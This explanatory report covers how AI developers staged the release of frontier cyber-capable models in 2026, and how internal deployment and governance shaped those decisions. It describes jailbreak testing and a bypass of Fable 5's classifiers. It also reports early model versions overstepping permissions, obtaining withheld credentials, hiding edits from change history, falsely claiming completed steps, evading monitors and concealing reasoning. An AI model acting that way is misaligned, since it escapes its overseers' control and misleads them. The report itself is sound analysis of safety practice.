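Pass conditions are hard to write for a model whose most dangerous ability is also its most useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the flaws remain until someone else finds them, but releasing it to everyone at once lets attackers start looking as soon as defenders do.

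In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted trusted access, which gives vetted security teams capabilities that the public does not get. The teams are supposed to find and fix flaws before the public gets a version of the model that blocks dangerous uses.

Defenders need a long head start because they have to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch and persuade people to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not yet patched. Publishing a patch can also help attackers. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives them "a complete blueprint" for exploiting the flaw. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for a Windows flaw that was already public.

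### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity work. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

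Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It said it would launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, to refine them on a less dangerous model. It also promised to report publicly on the project within 90 days, and published its first results after 45 days.

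Anthropic probably did run the trial on an Opus model. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic says that Opus 4.6, its best model before Mythos Preview, has no safeguards that block hacking requests. It describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of earlier ones, and says that an outside partner found Fable 5 better protected against such requests than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This suggests that Anthropic added blocking to at least one of the later Opus models. But Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement what it learned, so outsiders can't tell whether the trial improved Fable 5's safeguards.

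The last weeks before the public release are harder to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic waited for safeguards. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had developed strong enough safeguards for such models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The following week, TechTarget reported that Anthropic intended to release a Mythos model "in the coming weeks". On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said that the company and all other developers had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days later, 63 days after it announced Glasswing, and called the model's safeguards robust enough for general use.

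Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, points out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. Anthropic said it had been improving them for months, and that work could have happened to finish around the time of the filing. But the company had announced roughly when it would release the model before it considered the safeguards adequate. Because it had never said which tests they would have to pass, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had become willing to accept weaker ones.

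### How Fable 5 blocks dangerous uses

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and Anthropic informs the user. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards, and at first Anthropic gave it only to organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview.

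Sending a request to a weaker model annoys legitimate users less than refusing it does, but it is safe only if the weaker model cannot do much harm. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 does not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests.

Anthropic chose broad safeguards over a longer delay. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Fable 5 therefore passes most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would narrow the block as soon as it could and let some biomedical researchers use the model without it.

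Anthropic says the safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure measures how often users lose access to the stronger model, not how often the classifiers stop an attacker. If very few users are malicious, nearly all the affected sessions belong to people with legitimate questions. A low rate could also mean that the classifiers miss attacks.

The tests are better evidence about ordinary misuse than about determined attackers. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, but the testers did not try to bypass the safeguards. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. A determined attacker might invent a new method or spread an attack over many messages. Anthropic tested for this with an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could start over when blocked. Fable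 5 resisted it better than earlier public models did, but most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

Neither the 1,000-hour bounty programme nor the UK institute's tests had ruled out a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic also needed a way to catch attackers who got past the classifiers. It began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including requests that business customers send through other companies' cloud services. It can search this record for new jailbreaks and for attacks split across requests that look innocent individually. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Retention helps only if Anthropic notices an attack before it does serious damage, and business customers lose some privacy.

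### What the defenders found and repaired

Glasswing's partners search their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix their own products without announcing it.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

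Mozilla's results are the most useful because they include repairs and a comparison. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks a few months earlier. The two searches may also have differed in effort, but a twelvefold increase is hard to explain by effort alone. Because Mozilla maintains Firefox, it did not have to persuade anyone else to make the repairs.

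Progress in the open-source projects was slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals that Anthropic published in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
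| Repaired share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 17% of the possible flaws (6,376) and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The confirmed total includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. The model is less reliable at judging severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical. According to The Indian Express, they confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

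Human review is the slowest step, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the flaws it has confirmed. It has also started sending reports directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way without an independent check, so maintainers who were already short of time had to do much of the checking. The Indian Express reports that some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

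In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described checking five flaws that the model's report listed as confirmed. After hours of work, he was left with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe security flaws. They rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

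VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 repairs in seven months, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought that figure to a wider audience. KIberblick compared it with Anthropic's data and found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list of individual flaws. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is still less than 2% of the possible flaws and does not show how many users have installed the repairs.

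Eighteen days before Fable 5's release, maintainers had repaired only 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Help Net Security notes that finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available, but only 63 days separated the two releases. For most of these projects, the head start ended before the repairs were done, so public safety depended on Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic had made safeguards a condition of general release, but it had not required that the flaws be repaired first.

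A longer head start would help more if the number of serious flaws is limited. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that in the optimistic case, there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws to find and fix. If each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will need a new head start for each model.

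### Who got access and who did not

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology companies. On 2 June, Anthropic began admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The company acknowledged that the first group had included few organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. A successful attack in these sectors could endanger lives.

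One reason to start with large software suppliers is that a single repair to a common operating system protects hospitals and water companies that never use the model. But a supplier cannot repair software that a hospital has written or set up for itself. By the time it released Fable 5, Anthropic had announced places for about 200 of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers it estimated would eventually need the most advanced tools.

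Axios reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline in June for a larger trusted-access programme. When Anthropic opened its three-tier programme in October, it said it would move Glasswing's members to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic says every tier gives access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, so the tiers differ in what the safeguards allow.

Vetting always excludes some legitimate defenders. An independent researcher may be as skilled as a bank's security team but have no employer to vouch for them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models without safeguards. The complaint grows stronger as open-weight models improve, because attackers can then do more without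 OpenAI's models, and the limits mainly hinder defenders who follow them.

### How OpenAI and Google did it

OpenAI planned trusted access before Glasswing began. In December 2025, it said it would prepare for each new model as if the model could reach the "High" level for hacking, and would give the latest models for security work only to known groups (ITPro, *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*). The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for security teams that break into systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

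The general public had a much shorter wait for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than for a Mythos-class model from Anthropic. Despite the "Critical" rating, OpenAI said it would give paying ChatGPT users and software developers access within days of the first selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

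On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in one test of attacks on remote systems, while Astra refused all of them even with the permissions of the Blue tier. In a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32%. Astra therefore has much of the same ability, and the public's protection depends largely on Astra refusing to use it.

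After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was also concerned about what GPT-6 Cyber might do without being asked. In tests without special safety instructions, the model went beyond the permitted targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. OpenAI also requires customers to send requests from approved networks by default. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that outsiders have verified few of the company's results.

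Reports differ on how many of the flaws were fixed. The Vanguard USA, relaying another outlet, says the owners of the affected software had patched every flaw OpenAI's researchers found with the model. ETV Bharat reports that Mozilla had begun adding fixes to Firefox and that work on some of the Linux flaws was continuing. ETV Bharat's account is more plausible, since OpenAI had produced working attacks for 948 Linux flaws and sent maintainers 304 critical findings.

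OpenAI refined GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards after an early outside test, according to ETV Bharat. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tried the model in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the equipment that protects the electrical grid. OpenAI linked the change to this test. A restricted stage is supposed to produce this kind of learning.

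Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for only 13 days. On 30 September, it gave the model to its own teams and to organisations in its Fairwind programme, which vets them and forbids them to share or resell access. Product lead Tulsee Doshi said releasing the model in this order gave Google "more confidence" and put it in defenders' hands as soon as possible, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google said it would work on safeguards before widening access, including ones against cyberattacks and the misuse of the model for weapons.

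In *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, Schenck (2026) reported that access would expand once Google was convinced the model was robust enough. Google gave no date or measurable condition. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Thousands of Google employees had already been using the model, so the company had more evidence than partners could provide in 13 days. But the partners had little time to make repairs. Serious flaws that Mythos found took about two weeks on average to patch after someone had confirmed and reported them.

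The title of Google's announcement says Argon is "now available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free Gemini users still cannot use it.

| Model | First outside users in 2026 | Availability in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, announced 7 April | Never generally released; Anthropic offered its users Mythos 5 in June |
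| Claude Mythos 5 and later versions | Glasswing partners, 9 June | Approved security professionals |
| Claude Fable 5 and later versions | General public, 9 June | General public, with classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra and later versions | Selected organisations, 3 September | Paying ChatGPT users and developers, with limits on hacking requests |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with all approved ones to follow |
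| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners, 30 September | Paying developers, businesses and subscribers, since 13 October |

Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time on the American government's orders before restoring both.

### Marketing, scarce capacity or favoured customers

Calling a model too dangerous to release gives its developer free publicity. Because Anthropic had offered so little evidence, Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, wondered from the start whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". A restricted release also keeps most independent testers from checking the developer's claims. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing digital fingerprints of reports of flaws it was keeping secret. When it publishes a report, anyone can check that the text matches the fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the report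 since publishing the fingerprint, but not that the flaw was serious.

There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to turn the same Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. These are the company's own figures, but the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) acknowledged that such a claim builds "buzz", then checked one of Anthropic's examples himself. He found a recent fix in the OpenBSD operating system, surrounded by code that was 27 years old, as Anthropic had said. He concluded that the company's caution was justified.

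Garrity's main evidence against the danger is that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he attributes to Anthropic. But Anthropic reports flaws so that maintainers can fix them before attackers use them, and a successful programme would also produce a low number. The number is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would have done with the model. The curl reports are more damaging to Anthropic's case, because they suggest that its totals exaggerate how many serious flaws the model has found.

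A shortage of computing power may have been another reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The model cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice the price of Fable 5, which suggests that it was expensive to run. Anthropic was short of computing power by June. It included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until it had enough capacity. A shortage could explain why Anthropic admitted only a few organisations in April, but not why it limited them to cybersecurity work, gave them so much free use, or put strict classifiers on a model it was selling to everyone.

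Evidence is mixed on whether companies favoured good customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among Glasswing's first partners, and all three also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. But they also maintain software that much of the world depends on, and Anthropic offered access to open-source maintainers too. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that could not otherwise afford it.

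Google's second step looks more commercial. In September, Google said it would widen access first to paying developers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Payment is a weak reason to trust customers with a model that Google had just withheld on safety grounds. If the safeguards were good enough for anyone with a subscription, Google probably kept excluding free users more because of revenue or the cost of running the model than because of safety.

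## Use inside the company before release

A developer's own staff are usually the first users of a new model. Use by the developer's staff and systems is called internal deployment, and outsiders may learn about it months later or never. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026, so the first stage of its release was effectively internal deployment rather than access for the Glasswing partners.

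Before release, employees connect a model to tools that let it write and run code, start experiments and change files on the company's systems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with little supervision. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. A rule that applies only at release would never affect these models.

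### Risks that begin before release

Limiting who can use a model does not protect its weights, which are on the developer's servers as soon as training produces them. Withholding a model may even make theft more attractive, because a thief has no other way to get it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights and training systems as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. The company wants developers to protect them against both insiders and outsiders. Its own security standard for Opus 4 had not covered theft by the employees best placed to steal the model.

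A model can also take actions that nobody authorised. Employees may give it source code, access to internal systems and permission to work unattended, which few developers would give a model working for a stranger. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under internal evaluation shows that such actions can harm outsiders before a release. The following month, OpenAI mentioned the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and acknowledged there that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities.

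Finally, a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor. If the model generates training data or writes tests for the next one, an unnoticed flaw could carry over. Faster research also leaves less time to understand each model before a stronger one arrives. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this is already a practical concern. A company that withholds a model from the public but uses it for research may therefore build a more dangerous model sooner, while outsiders know only about the older ones.

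### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried the company enough to add a 24-hour testing period, described in the model's system card. During that period, only a small group could test the first usable version, and other staff could not run it in agentic tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems.

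Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen sets of tests at the same time. They gave the model a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding tools. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the combined findings before lifting the block.

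The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing unwanted goals. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have finished steps that it had made up. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic gave its staff access to the model on 24 February.

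The review missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. Many of the worst failures were rare and happened in long working sessions, which the automated tests simulated poorly. The small test group could not try the model in as many situations as the whole staff would, but a larger group would have defeated the purpose of the review. The 24-hour limit also led the team to focus on blatant failures.

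Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. A researcher asked one version to stop a particular evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite warnings to be careful. Another version posted an employee's technical material on a public web page, which the employee had not wanted. In several cases, the model got hold of login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. Occasionally it hid what it had done. One version found a way to edit files without permission, then made sure the edits would not appear in the change history.

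Anthropic believes these were reckless attempts to finish assigned tasks, not signs of a hidden goal. Its monitoring also found them to be very rare, detecting attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. At a rate just below that, a million responses would still contain almost 100 attempts. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. Because the model was so capable and reliable, staff gave it harder tasks, more access and less supervision, so its rare failures could do more damage.

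The internal stage improved the model. Anthropic changed the training several times with these incidents in mind, and it had not seen the same kinds of severe misbehaviour in the final version, though the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. This is more specific evidence of learning than Anthropic has offered for the step from Glasswing to Fable 5. But the company admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. It had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

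### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI also found that its tests had missed failures that appeared in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused access to a long-horizon model, which was trained to work on a task for a long time without help. Limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure. The company used these failures to design new tests and to improve the model's behaviour on long tasks. It also gave users more insight into what the model was doing and more control over it, then restored limited access.

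Long tasks are riskier partly because they give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance is 0.1% at each step and the steps are independent, a 10-step task has about a 1% chance of at least one unwanted action, and a 500-step task has about a 39% chance. A monitor that checks each step separately may also miss a series of actions that are harmful only in combination, so OpenAI added monitoring of the whole sequence.

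OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. Developers therefore also need to watch models closely in use and be able to pause or withdraw access. This is the usual argument for staged release, applied to a company's own employees. Pausing is also easier before release, because no customers are using the model and the company controls every copy. OpenAI's pause is a good example of a stage working as intended, because OpenAI stopped using the model after a bad finding and made specific changes. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the failures and repairs, which it published after restoring access.

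OpenAI then tightened its rules for internal work more generally. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes measures the company had announced by August, including stronger isolation for untrusted code, stricter network limits and fewer permanent access rights. The strictest controls applied to GPT-6 Astra and other work related to hacking. OpenAI kept a significant number of computing jobs paused until it could move them to better-protected systems, giving priority to safety research. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, it later introduced Control Room, a system for monitoring the computing jobs that models run inside the company and quickly stopping dangerous ones.

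### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

In August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that by the end of November, the company had pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, paused general releases and delayed the training of its next model.

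On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also announced that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental and, in Amodei's view, a small first step. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build an even better one. He thinks that models cannot yet build their successors without people, but could soon be able to.

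In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits on this process as one of five principles for legislation. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

A 14-day wait would probably slow research very little, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 20% faster. The work they do in 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they would lose just over two days by waiting. They would lose 10 days in a 60-day wait and 15 in a 90-day wait. The loss would be greater if each new model sped up research by much more than the last, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

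The main benefit of the shorter wait may therefore be time to study a model before it influences the next one. Two weeks is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for Mythos Preview. The rule also seems to let staff use the model for other work, which could expose failures that tests miss. But as The Business Times describes it, the rule sets only a waiting period and doesn't require the model to pass any test before it is used in capability research.

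Anthropic will also have to decide what the rule covers. A model that improves the company's programming tools indirectly helps everyone who uses them, including the researchers working on the next model. It is unclear whether a modest improvement like Model 2 would count as advancing the frontier. The wait begins after training, but Anthropic's staff were using early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still changing how it trained the model. If the rule does not cover such versions, they could contribute to later models before the 14 days begin. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators who are supposed to have access similar to that of employees, which would let them check how the company applies the rule much more easily than the public could.

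### Staff warnings and the companies' replies

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm inside both companies. More than two dozen sources told Axios that AI was becoming more powerful much faster than people were learning to control it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

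One concern reportedly raised by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can learn to get the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. Another concern was that some advanced models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers often look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, so this would weaken one of their main safeguards. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes one researcher's warning that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

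Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, they thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Business Today mentions a possible compromise of offering advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would limit what outsiders could do with a model, but the company would still face the risks of using it internally.

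OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Those requirements address the fear of a rushed launch, but not the argument that training itself should stop. Anthropic's spokesperson, also quoted by IBTimes UK, said that a model is not safe just because only the company's staff can use it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if this proved expensive. Anthropic agreed with part of the criticism, and its waiting period was at least a modest step toward addressing it.

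The sources are anonymous, and the most worried employees may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter, so the number of sources does not show how common their views are. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders cannot independently judge the danger because the companies keep the details of unreleased models secret. Anthropic had published some evidence of concealment in April. It examined the internal workings of early versions of Mythos Preview during cover-ups and found signs of deception even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Such cases made up less than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear ones in the final version. The claim that concealment has become a serious problem in newer, unreleased models therefore rests mainly on the employees' accounts.

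## Who can delay or approve a release

Employees who think a model is unsafe can warn their managers or talk to reporters, but a few executives decide whether to release it. A safety committee, the board, a business partner or a government may be able to stop a release if it learns of the plan in time.

### Executives and the staff who advise them

Chief executives can see almost all the information about a model and stop almost any release. Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's gpt-oss twice without needing anyone's permission. At OpenAI, a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model. Safety staff at both companies can examine unreleased models, but they work for the people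 they advise.

An internal review also depends on someone submitting the model. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, describes a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need review by a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice.

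### Boards

A board can replace the chief executive, but this is a clumsy way to control a release. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, the company agreed that its board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the safety framework permitted it. OpenAI also agreed that directors must consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security, which should rule out lost revenue as an argument against delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, considers this second commitment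 the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could request delays until safeguards were ready, but would not say whether it had. Anthropic's executives do not need their board's approval for a release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, which gives it influence over the company but no quick way to stop a launch.

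### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early form of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India, months before OpenAI announced the model. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such uses first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

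Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with results from an early version of GPT-4 and agreed with Kokotajlo that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. Shaw said the board approved the tests later. The claim that the board failed to act after Microsoft skipped the review rests on Kokotajlo's account.

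According to Hagey, one of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval by chance, when an employee mentioned it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had brought it up at the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for the records and found approval for only one.

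The joint board had the authority to stop the test, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it without asking. OpenAI could have made the approval harder to skip by withholding the model until the board approved the test. The directors needed a source of information other than the executives they supervised.

### The American government in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the order set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation was voluntary, and officials were still working out the details when they first intervened in a release.

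| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers |
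| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

The government used export controls against Fable 5 rather than the new order. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

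Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. The researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government said it imposed the controls to protect national security, because hostile users might bypass the safeguards. When it lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm, saying Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had created a cyber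 weapon.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had not given anyone access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. According to Anthropic, the technique had worked only on requests within a safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the company blocks as a precaution.

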